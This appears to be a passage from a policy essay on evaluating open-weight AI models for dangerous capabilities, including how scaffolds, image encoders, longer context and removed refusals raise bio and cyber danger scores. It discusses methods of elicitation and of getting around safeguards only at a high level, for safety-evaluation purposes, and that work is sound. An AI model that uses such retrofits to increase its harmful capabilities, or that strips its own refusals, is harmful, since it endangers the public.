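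Other researchers have tested a different type of model this way. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers had left hazardous data out of its training. The researchers found that fine-tuning could restore some of the missing ability, and that the unmodified model's internal activity already held information relevant to how harmful a virus is, which a simple statistical tool could extract. Prompting the released model and reading its answers would not have revealed this.

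Among frontier language models, gpt-oss was the only example of such testing that Casper and colleagues knew of. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to go further than OpenAI's did. They say a worst-case analysis should cover changes such as merging a model with others, training a new model on its outputs, and inserting hidden triggers. These three changes alter or copy what the model has learned, but none gives it a new kind of input.

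## The case for testing only the model that ships

The shipped configuration is well defined. Anyone who downloads it can rerun the developer's tests on the same file, and the developer is answerable for everything in it. Both advantages weaken when the developer also tests what other people might add.

Much of the public argument for limiting developers' duties comes from comments on draft voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. The guidance covered the misuse of powerful general-purpose models and was addressed to the companies that first develop them. Trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups objected to various parts of the draft, so anyone arguing for testing only the released model has to assemble the case from their objections and from academic work on marginal risk.

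### Nobody can list every change

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that favours open development, argued in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-1 Initial Public Draft* that a model's developer cannot foresee every use of a capability such as summarising text. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task, but the risks are very different. SIIA, a software trade association with nearly 400 members, argued in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) that how open a model is affects how well anyone can foresee its misuse. It wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it exists.

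The number of possible versions supports their case. Suppose outsiders could give the example model any of four scaffolds or none, any of three image encoders or none, and one of three context lengths, and could keep or remove its refusals. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 versions, each of which would need its own elicitation, before anyone fine-tunes the model on a subject. Casper and colleagues see a similar problem in evaluating the thousands of open models already in circulation, since their architectures vary and new ones keep arriving.

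But a developer needs only a rough estimate of the highest of the 120 results. If additions mostly help, one version with a good scaffold, the best available encoder and the longest context will come close to it. Additions can also interfere with each other, so it would be worth testing a few versions with only some of them. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as tracking the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible.

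Developers already accept incomplete coverage when they test the shipped model, since nobody can try every prompt. The AI Alliance doesn't demand completeness either, writing that open developers "can and should identify the most significant" misuse risks. Some modifications will still surprise everyone, so developers shouldn't treat a passed test as proof of safety, but they should still test the obvious ones.

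### Whoever adds the part should answer for it

The AI Alliance divides building an application into seven steps, from defining its purpose to monitoring it in use. Different organisations carry out different steps, and each step can add or reduce risk. The group asked NIST either to cover everyone involved or to limit developers' duties to the risks they are uniquely placed to handle. Otherwise, it warned, developers would have to "micromanage" other people's businesses.

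Some evidence for this view comes from *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a joint comment by CDT and Data & Society, two non-profits that study technology's effects on society. It cites research in which tests of a base model often failed to predict the risks of applications built on it. For example, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear might be a fair measure of its power to manipulate, but it means little in an application that sets reminders. By the same reasoning, a hospital that adds an image encoder for reading scans will learn more from testing the modified model on its own scans than the developer could from a general test.

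Neither law nor custom has settled how the developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found no established norms for this and asked developers to state which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they leave to others. Nearly three years later, Tse and colleagues still treat accountability for harmful modifications as an open question, though European Union law now gives some people who modify models duties of their own.

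Leaving the test to the modifier works for the hospital but not for the malicious users that dangerous capability assessments are concerned with. Someone who adds a scaffold to break into a company's network won't run a safety test first, and making that person liable afterwards doesn't undo the release of the weights. An honest modifier may also lack the means to test, because a small team that republishes a model with image input probably has no biosecurity expert. The developer can't rely on its licence either. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on using the original model often disappear when people upload altered versions.

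Sharing the duties also requires some testing by the developer. CDT and Data & Society want developers to tell deployers how easily a model's safeguards fail once somebody adapts it. A developer can hardly tell them this without adapting the model first or paying someone else to. The two groups also recommend giving red teams (testers who play the attacker) any tools that the developer plans to ship. If the developer expects people to commonly use the model with an agent scaffold, the red team should have that scaffold too. On this point the two groups are closer to the supporters of modified testing than to its critics.

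Other commenters cared more about what happens after a bad result. Jung (2024), in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, objected to the draft because it would discourage open releases. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for guidance tailored to open and closed models, and for a way to report misuse after release. The four fuller submissions compare as follows:

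| Commenter | Main request | Position on testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Give every party in the supply chain its own duties | Supports red-teaming by the developer |
| SIIA | Cover the whole supply chain and ask only for what is feasible | Takes no position on modified versions |
| CDT and Data & Society | Better documentation and more outside expertise | Wants red teams to have planned tools and expected scaffolds |
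| Jung | Separate guidance for open models that weighs benefits | Objects to limits on release; takes no position on modified versions |

None of the four rejects testing modified models. The AI Alliance and SIIA want other parties to share the work, and a developer could test one or two obvious additions without going against either.

### What a release adds to what people already have

The best argument for testing only the shipped model concerns marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond a baseline such as closed models or older technologies like web search. Kapoor and colleagues assess it in six steps. The analyst identifies a threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could meet it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier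 studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) urged the government to focus on marginal risk, and the AI Alliance, SIIA and Jung all wanted NIST to adopt that focus. They could cite NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies, including weaker AI models. It must also be a risk that future open models would add to the risk from those already released.

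The last condition matters most for retrofits. A scaffold is ordinary software that can often run with more than one model. Lee and colleagues attached an image encoder from one open model to a different open model. If anyone can make the same addition to last year's model, then what the addition makes possible can't be attributed to the new release.

In symbols, let the old model score s₁ on a danger test as shipped and gain g₁ from a retrofit, and let the new model score s₂ and gain g₂. With the retrofit on both, the new model's lead is

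(s₂ + g₂) − (s₁ + g₁) = (s₂ − s₁) + (g₂ − g₁).

If the retrofit helps both models equally, the second bracket is zero, and comparing the models as shipped gives the right answer with much less effort.

However, a better model may get more out of the same search engine or terminal, so there is no general reason to expect equal gains. The smaller models that Yao and colleagues tested used tools badly when given only examples to follow, so a scaffold that was nearly useless to one model could help its successor a great deal.

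Kapoor and colleagues' own clearest case of added risk also came from modified models. They looked closely at two threats, and judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. That was in February 2024, when they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network, so the assessment needs redoing. The other threat was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where they judged the added risk considerable. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and others could then use those versions with little skill. A test of the original image model might have missed much of this risk.

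### Comparing like with like

Marginal risk is the difference between two models' scores, so it depends on how the tester treats both models. In a hypothetical example, an older open model scores 40 on a danger test as shipped and 50 with tools. A new model scores 42 as shipped and 62 with tools, because it uses them better. The new model's marginal risk is 2 points if the tester runs both models as shipped and 12 points if both have tools.

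| Comparison | New model | Old model | Apparent added capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model with tools, old model as shipped | 62 | 40 | 22 |
| Both as shipped | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| Both with tools | 62 | 50 | 12 |

Giving tools only to the new model nearly doubles its apparent lead, because the tester credits it with an improvement that anyone could have made to the old one. Testing both as shipped almost hides the lead, because a gap of two points on a test of 100 questions could easily be chance. The developer would then reasonably report no meaningful increase.

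Comparing models only as shipped can also be unfair to the developer. If the new model came with built-in tools and the old one did not, the comparison would again give the new model a lead of 22. Developers who care about marginal risk therefore have their own reason to test the older model with the same tools.

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, which probably made the release look riskier than it was. CDT and Data & Society had warned of a similar problem a year earlier, when they wrote that differences in method make it hard to interpret a gap between a new model and the older one used as its stand-in.

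Comparing models on equal terms takes work because scaffolds improve. A score of 50 from last year may understate what the old model can do with this year's software, so somebody has to run the test again. The choice of baseline matters too. A closed model might score 70 and still be less useful to an attacker than an open model that scores 60, because its host can block misuse. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that such protections work, since users have got around them. Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which testers often struggle to establish. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

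### Many small steps

Even a fair comparison with the previous release can miss a growing danger. Suppose a score of 60 on the same test is unacceptable, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best open model already available. If the best open model now scores 40 as shipped and each new release adds three points, every release passes, including the seventh, which scores 61.

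If tools add 12 points to every model in the series, comparing the models as shipped correctly measures the improvement from one release to the next. But the third release scores 49 as shipped and 61 with tools, so the modified models cross the line four releases before the shipped models do.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable. The problem is worse when several companies take turns releasing models, because each compares its model with a competitor's latest release and nobody is responsible for the total risk. NTIA's condition about models already released has the same weakness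 if developers use it as a release rule, since every release raises the baseline for the next. NTIA did not intend the condition as permission to match an unsafe model.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reasonably reply that a developer achieves little by holding back a model if an equally capable one is already available for download. They can also argue that defences may improve along with the models, so a score of 60 could be less dangerous in three years than it is today. Kapoor and colleagues include future defences in their method for this reason.

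Both answers are sound but limited. Evidence of better defences justifies raising the limit, but a developer that looks only at the previous release hasn't set one. The point about a single developer is a reason for developers to agree on a limit together, and it doesn't apply to the release that first takes modified open models over the limit.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. They want the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standard evaluation for one that matches them, and lighter measures for one well below them. They also recommend that developers periodically check whether the threshold should change given the cumulative trend. This keeps testing proportionate, as the commenters wanted, without judging safety only by comparison with the last release.

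### Releases that might never happen

A worst-case test measures what a capable attacker might achieve, but not how likely anyone is to try. Critics fear that a developer or regulator will treat the result as a forecast and stop a release whose benefits are much more certain.

Jung called the NIST draft "inherently hostile" to open models. NIST advised developers to release weights only when they had adequately managed the risks of misuse, and otherwise to change, delay or cancel the release. Some of its suggested safeguards, such as returning to an earlier version, are impossible once the weights are public. Jung acknowledged that two of the recommended practices already involved comparing a new model with existing ones, but found only one mention of weighing benefits, in a footnote on the last page. SIIA worried that people would take "managing" a risk to mean reducing it to zero, and that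 legislators would turn voluntary advice into law, as it said Colorado had done with earlier NIST guidance.

Open models offer considerable benefits that are at stake here. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that simulates human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would suppress. They also estimate that the computing to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, more than many companies that build on such models could afford. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can run open models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks. In 2024, NTIA opposed a ban on open weights, partly because it would have cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks, but did not rule out later restrictions.

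However, a developer can test modified versions of a model and still release it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss after its own worst-case tests. Even a worrying result need not lead the developer to cancel the release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Tse and colleagues would let developers respond to a moderate risk by giving vetted researchers access first, or by hosting the model while they evaluate an open release.

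SIIA warned that publishing details of a model's risks could expose a company to legal liability, which gives developers a reason not to look for them. But without a test, developers and regulators can only speculate about the worst case. NTIA noted that most research on open-weight models uses ones that are already public, so proof of a serious risk might arrive only after the release that caused it. Testing likely modifications before release is one of the few ways to learn sooner.

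The benefit to defenders has also become less certain. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. Attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders have to cover every weakness and may not trust an unreliable model inside a critical system.

Many of the benefits also come from changing the model. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the gain in innovation and research to the freedom to customise open weights, and a security team that runs a model on its own machines will probably connect it to its own tools. A developer that counts these adapted versions among the reasons to release a model should include them when it assesses the risks.

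## Using a safety margin or a stronger model in place of the test

A developer may agree that outsiders' modifications matter but not want to build them itself. It can still publish the weights if it has good reason to think that no likely modification would raise the model to the danger threshold. It could test a stronger model instead, or a similar model that already has the feature a modification would add. It could also supply by hand, during testing, what the modification would provide. Or it could test the model only as released and withhold it if it scores close to the threshold.

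These methods usually cost less than the real test. Each depends on an assumption that the developer can't fully check without running that test.

### A stronger model as the ceiling

Suppose the example model's developer can test a closed model that accepts images, handles tools well and generally outperforms the example model. If this stand-in stays below the threshold, the example model with an image encoder and a scaffold should stay below it too. The developer has to assume that the stand-in is at least as good as the modified model at every step that matters to an attacker, and that testers have brought out the stand-in's best performance.

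Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could get out of a closed model, either by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This use is sound because an attacker who works around o3's safeguards should get no more than o3 gives without them. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

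They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. They had tested both models, so the comparison helped them interpret test results rather than replace testing.

o3 would have been an unreliable replacement for the test. Published accounts disagree on whether it or the fine-tuned gpt-oss did better on the multiple-choice test of hands-on and obscure biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point above o3, OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best model, and Zhang reports gpt-oss 1.2 points below. Some of the tests had confidence intervals several points wide, so this was in effect a tie.

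A tie with o3 would matter less if o3 had been far below the High threshold, but METR describes it as close. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. OpenAI could not have determined whether gpt-oss was High by comparing it with ChatGPT Agent, because a weaker model could be above or below the threshold.

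A stand-in can therefore clear a model but can't show that it is dangerous, and useful stand-ins become scarcer as closed models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that no model before 2026 had finished a particular long simulated cyberattack. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A developer who wants a closed model safely below a cybersecurity threshold may now have to pick an older one, which the new open model might already match.

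A stand-in can also score higher overall than the modified model and still be less dangerous. Suppose the stand-in scores 80 at planning and 40 at fixing failed experiments, while the modified model scores 60 and 50. The stand-in has the higher average, 60 against 55, but if failed experiments stop most attackers, the modified model is more dangerous. An attacker could also use the stand-in for planning and the modified model for fixing failed experiments.

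*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings do shift in this way. The study tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, measuring what each model knew, how well its safeguards held under pressure, and how usable its answers were once it complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so a model's position on one was a poor guide to its position on another. This is only partial support, because one measure concerns safeguards rather than ability. The study also left out image input and long-running agents.

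A stronger model can be a poor substitute for the modified one if its capabilities are poorly elicited. In an early experiment, METR (2024) ran GPT-4 in a very simple scaffold of its own and in versions of two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent. GPT-4 did noticeably worse in the open-source scaffolds. A developer who tested a strong model in a bad scaffold would set too low an estimate of the modified model's maximum capability and, without a score for the modified model, would not discover the mistake.

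### A similar model that already has the feature

To find out how much web browsing could add to DeepSeek R1, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research product that apparently ran on R1 with browsing added. They did not modify R1 themselves. A developer could similarly estimate the effect of adding image input or a longer context to its own model by testing a similar model that already has the feature. It would have to assume that the feature helps both models about equally.

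Wallace and colleagues write that Perplexity's product is "implied" to use R1, citing a news article and two social media posts from January and February 2025. The version of R1 in OpenAI's comparison came out that May, so the product may have run on an older version. Perplexity also built the product for ordinary research questions and had no reason to tune it for tests about pathogens. Its score is a reasonable guess at what browsing adds, but not an upper bound.

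If browsing could have helped R1 more than Perplexity's product showed, OpenAI's estimate erred on the side of caution, because gpt-oss added less to what attackers already had than the comparison suggested. But if a developer used the same kind of stand-in to set an upper bound on its own model's capabilities, a low estimate would make the release look safer than it is.

Borrowing the gain works better than borrowing the score. The developer runs the similar model with and without the feature and adds the difference to its own model's result:

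estimated score = shipped score + (similar model with the feature − similar model without it).

This allows for one model being better overall, but it still assumes equal gains. The InternVL project's image-capable version of gpt-oss-20b did worse on a general benchmark of image questions than its sister model built on Qwen. If gains on a danger test followed the same pattern, OpenAI would have overestimated its model's gain by using Qwen's figure, and Qwen's developer would have underestimated its model's gain by using OpenAI's.

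### Supplying the missing ability by hand

A developer can also have a person do what the retrofit would do. To estimate what image input might add, the developer could have a biologist describe each photograph in a test and have the text-only model answer from the descriptions. To imitate a longer context window, someone who knows a set of documents could pick out the relevant passages and paste them into the model's existing window. The developer then has to assume that the person does this at least as well as the retrofit would.

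For photographs, a model given an expert's written description will plausibly often score at least as high as one with an image encoder. An expert describing a failed cell culture will mention the cloudy patch that matters, which does part of the diagnosis for the model, while a model with an image encoder has to work out for itself what is important. If the expert knows the answer, the description may give it away and make the score too high, which is a safe error when testers want an upper bound. The danger is that the expert misses a detail the model could have seen in the picture, which would make the score too low. Testers could reduce that risk by letting the model ask the expert questions.

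OpenAI could have tried this with the 221 picture questions it left out of the virology test. Describing the pictures would have taken one virologist about 37 hours, assuming ten minutes each.

Hand-picked passages should also make the score too high in most cases, since few search tools choose as well as someone who knows the answer. But the score could be too low when the useful connection is between two passages that nobody has thought to put together. The person choosing would leave them out, while a model with the whole collection in its context window might notice the connection.

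OpenAI supplied help by hand in its cybersecurity tests. It tested the model on each simulated network in three ways: with only the goal and an access key, with a rough plan of attack, and with part of the code for a solution. A better scaffold might help a model plan, but a model that fails even when given a plan probably wouldn't succeed with that help alone. However, gpt-oss often misjudged time limits, and a scaffold that tracks time might fix that problem where a plan doesn't. The tests therefore put a bound only on how much the kind of help the testers gave could improve the model's performance.

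### A gap below the threshold

The simplest substitute is a fixed safety margin. If *s* is the shipped model's score, *T* the threshold and *M* the margin, the developer releases the model only if

s + M < T.

The margin has to cover the largest gain outsiders are likely to get, including gains from several retrofits at once, plus the error in measuring *s*. In an example evaluation protocol from METR (2024), the developer decides how much risk it will accept and estimates how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. It then measures its own model, adjusts the score upwards for improvements people might still make, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. METR notes that a decision to publish the weights has to allow for further fine-tuning by others. The same reasoning applies to added parts.

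A margin is only useful on a test where scores rise gradually. Every model OpenAI tested scored 0% on its simulated networks without help, and a zero doesn't show whether the model is one step or twenty steps from success. METR wanted a continuous score partly so that a developer could describe its safety buffer in terms of it.

The threshold also needs a limit on effort. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, a threshold with no compute budget is "implicitly permissive at higher compute". Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

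1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt and α allows for a model repeating its own mistakes. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time will solve a task within 12 attempts 46% of the time. With 100 attempts the figure is 99%. The same weights could pass a threshold of 60% at OpenAI's usual 12 attempts and fail it badly when an attacker can afford more.

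### A worked example

Suppose the danger threshold is 60, and the example model scores 45 as shipped except that its refusals have been removed. A stronger closed model scores 57. The developer uses a similar model, or a test with expert descriptions, to estimate that image input would add 10 points, give or take 6. These numbers are invented.

| Method | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped configuration alone | 45 is below 60 | Release |
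| Stronger stand-in | 57 is below 60 | Release |
| Estimated gain, middle value | 45 + 10 = 55 | Release |
| Estimated gain, top of the range | 45 + 16 = 61 | Hold back |
| Fixed margin of 10 | 45 + 10 = 55 | Release |
| Fixed margin of 20 | 45 + 20 = 65 | Hold back |

The stand-in and the estimated gain conflict even where they lead to the same decision. If the stand-in's score of 57 is a ceiling, image input can add at most 12 points, yet the estimate allows up to 16. If the estimate's error range is a 95% interval and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 26% chance that the gain exceeds 12 points, which would mean 57 isn't a ceiling. There is about a 5% chance that the gain reaches 15 points, which would take the model to the threshold. The stand-in's score also has measurement error, and an error of only 3 points could bring it to the threshold.

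Whether 5% is acceptable depends on who should bear the uncertainty. Under METR's protocol, a developer who needs to be 95% confident treats the model as above the threshold unless the whole confidence interval lies below it. The estimate here runs from 49 to 61, so the developer would hold the model back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its rule on the lower end of the interval, so that one lucky run doesn't decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The lower end here is 49, so the developer would release the model. This rule prevents false alarms, which is reasonable when the developer can test again later. METR's rule fits open-weight releases better because a false all-clear can't be undone.

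The developer can build the retrofit and test it instead of choosing between the methods, and it can use the estimate to decide when that would be worth doing. A model that scores below 44 as shipped would stay under the threshold even with the largest expected gain, and one that scores 56 or more would reach it even with the smallest. Between those scores, the estimate can't show whether the model would reach the threshold, and 45 is just inside that range.

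### How large published margins are

METR's GPT-4 experiment was an early attempt to find out how large a safety margin should be. The researchers used 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as fixing a server or answering research questions. OpenAI's further training of the base model had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. METR then improved the scaffold with better prompts, tools for browsing and viewing images, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions. These changes added another 8 points, from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

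Both of those success rates had an error of about plus or minus 6 points. If the errors are independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points, so a developer might use the same experiment to justify a safety margin of either 8 or 16 points. METR also expected that substantial further gains were possible, and the tasks did not test for dangerous capabilities.

The protocol also gives a numerical limit. METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, and each level's tasks take about four times as long as those in the level below. It adds the model's average success rates across levels to get *L*, and the model's time horizon is 4^L minutes. A model that completed every task in the lowest three levels and nothing longer would have an *L* of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes. METR considered a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1%) unlikely if the horizon was under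 one hour, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold.

METR called that limit "very conservative", but it was judging autonomous AI systems, not retrofits. A good scaffold could still use up a lot of the margin. If it raised the success rate by 20 percentage points at each of three levels, *L* would rise by 0.6 and the horizon would grow by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. A model measured at 30 minutes would then reach about 69 minutes.

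A developer can also express the margin in training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* uses a measure called compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to match the improvement from an enhancement. If tools were worth a factor of five, the developer of the example model could ask what a model trained with five times the compute, or 9 × 10^25 operations, would be able to do. This helps only if someone has tested such a model for the same dangers.

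Companies' safety policies make margins hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria informed by practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. When a threshold isn't measurable, nobody outside the company can tell how far below it a model is.

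Tse and colleagues distinguish red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer should take more precautions. They argue that the yellow line needs to be further from the red line for open-weight models than for closed ones, so that the warning comes earlier, because a closed model's safeguards and restricted access can reduce some of the risk.

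A margin that suits one model may also be too small for the next. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between models with and without safeguards widened with model size in both families they tested, so a margin measured on a small model might not cover a large one. Their result is a reason to be cautious about reusing any margin, but it concerns safeguards and doesn't measure what retrofits add.

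Checking whether a margin was large enough would require scoring a model at release, letting outsiders improve it for a year or two, and scoring the best version on the same test. The gpt-oss experiments are a partial substitute, although OpenAI ran them itself before release. In cybersecurity, none of OpenAI's extra elicitation methods added more than four points, so a margin of 8 would have covered each of them. On the long-form biology questions, the score rose from about zero to above the experts' 20%, and a margin of 16 would have been too small. Much of that rise came from removing refusals, so a developer who relies on a margin should at least remove refusals before measuring *s*.

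METR considered both developers' regular testing, where a margin has to last only until the next round of evaluation, and the possibility that someone steals the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can test the model again, but it can't withdraw the model if the result is bad. The margin therefore has to cover every improvement in scaffolds, encoders and context methods for as long as people use the model.

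## How much tools, vision and longer context add to dangerous capabilities

To choose a safety margin, a developer needs to know roughly how much outsiders' additions increase a model's dangerous capabilities. The cleanest way to measure the gain from an addition is to keep the model's weights and the tasks the same and change only that addition. Researchers have come close to this with biological design tools, and found a fairly small average gain. Image input makes a large difference on questions that depend on a picture, but most of the measurements use harmless science questions. The effect of longer context is the hardest to judge, because common tests of dangerous capabilities leave it little room to help.

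### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted gains measured on very different tests into training compute so that they could compare them. Four extra points on a chemistry quiz may be worth more or less than four on a coding test. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement such as a search tool, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to match that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

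One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The tools barely helped with translation, even though they included a translator.

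Often nobody had trained a plain model of the right size to compare. In some of these cases Davidson and colleagues assumed that each multiplication of compute adds the same number of points. If *r* times the compute adds *G* points and the enhancement adds *g*, then

compute-equivalent gain = r^(g/G).

On one mathematics test, 200 times the compute added 20 points and a better way of checking answers added 8, so the better checking was equivalent to an estimated 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)). On a question-answering test, ten times the compute added 15 points and an agent scaffold added 39, so the scaffold was equivalent to about 400 times the compute (10^(39/15)). The survey describes this second estimate as very uncertain. It is based on two data points, and the formula becomes unreliable when an enhancement adds more points than the extra compute does.

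Measured by the extra training compute needed to match them, most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose figures they used had reason to pick tests that favored their own techniques. The measure also doesn't work for many scaffolds. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of extra training compute would match a scaffold that lets it do so. The survey therefore gives no figure for several of the agents most relevant to cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities to use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound.

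Later results suggest that the 2023 figures overstate how much switching scaffolds improves performance today. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares scores on a set of coding tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points. The second range mixes two models and covers fewer scaffolds, and high scores leave less room to improve, so the effect of scaffolds may have shrunk less than these ranges suggest. Still, scaffolds plausibly matter less once developers train their models to work as agents.

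### Biology with design tools

In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 30 harmful protein-design tasks. Each model first proposed changes to a protein without help. It then got access to six kinds of biological evidence from specialised software and could revise its proposals over up to four rounds. The researchers scored the proposals without making any proteins, using laboratory measurements that other scientists had already published. About 16% of the final proposals had no published measurement, so software estimated their scores. A score of 0 means the proposed changes were as dangerous as the average measured change to that protein, and a score of 1 means they were one standard deviation more dangerous.

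The average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, and 13 of the 15 models improved. The results for the five open-weight models were:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.519 | 0.631 | +0.112 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.394 | 0.492 | +0.098 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.276 | 0.483 | +0.207 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.401 | 0.428 | +0.027 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.428 | 0.416 | −0.012 |

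The average gain for these five was 0.086. None of them refused a task, so refusals can't have distorted the comparison. Refusals did distort the overall average, because the largest gain in the study, 0.47, came from Claude Fable 5, a closed model that refused 87 of its 90 attempts. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.116 to 0.091.

Tools also changed which model looked more dangerous. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored well above V4 Pro without tools but below it with them. Testing the two only without tools would therefore have produced the wrong ranking for an attacker who has them.

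However, much of the danger was present without the tools. Without them, 21.4% of the proposals fell in the most dangerous tenth of measured changes, compared with the 10% expected from random picks. With tools, the share was 23.5%. The tools improved the average proposal more clearly than they increased the share of the most dangerous ones.

Wang and colleagues found that models with low initial scores tended to gain more. Part of this may be chance, since a model that scores low through bad luck the first time will usually do better the second. The researchers also ran every model at a low reasoning setting to save time and money, and more reasoning could have raised either score. Some models did worse when the software measured the wrong property for the task and they relied on the result anyway.

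The study doesn't show how much the language model contributed once the software was available. Anyone can run much of this kind of software without a language model, and Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinary search program using the same tools. An expert might therefore gain less from the modified model than its score suggests, while a novice might gain more because the model can do work the novice couldn't. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of how well models use protein-design software, concludes that models can lower the barrier by finding information, choosing a tool and running it.

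### Scaffolds, coding and cyberattacks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no time limit on commands. Changing the scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the simplest scaffold and 1.3 million in one of the others, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three.

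Cheaper attempts help an attacker with a fixed budget even if the success rate stays the same. If the cost per attempt halves, the attacker can try twice as often. For a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, going from 12 to 24 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 46% to 71%. Tests of dangerous capabilities that fix the number of attempts would miss this gain.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) similarly reports that the model's performance on two agent benchmarks stayed robust across scaffolds, although DeepSeek has an interest in reporting that. Earlier open models seem to have been more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), moving to Anthropic's agent software improved GLM-4.6 by 10.6% and MiniMax-M2 by 8.6%. That comparison used only ten scenarios, so one or two lucky runs could account for much of the difference.

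These comparisons all use harmless tasks and working scaffolds. They suggest that a developer who tests a current model in one decent scaffold will probably get a fair idea of its ability in other general-purpose ones. They don't justify testing it without a scaffold, since a model that can't run commands will fail tasks that require them.

Tests of actual attack skills are less conclusive. Wallace and colleagues did not try elaborate scaffolds on gpt-oss, and the test in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network compared models, not scaffolds. Jin and colleagues also gave tools to three models in a cybersecurity pilot, mainly to check that their method would work outside biology and chemistry. Developers still choose agent designs mostly by rule of thumb, according to *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026).

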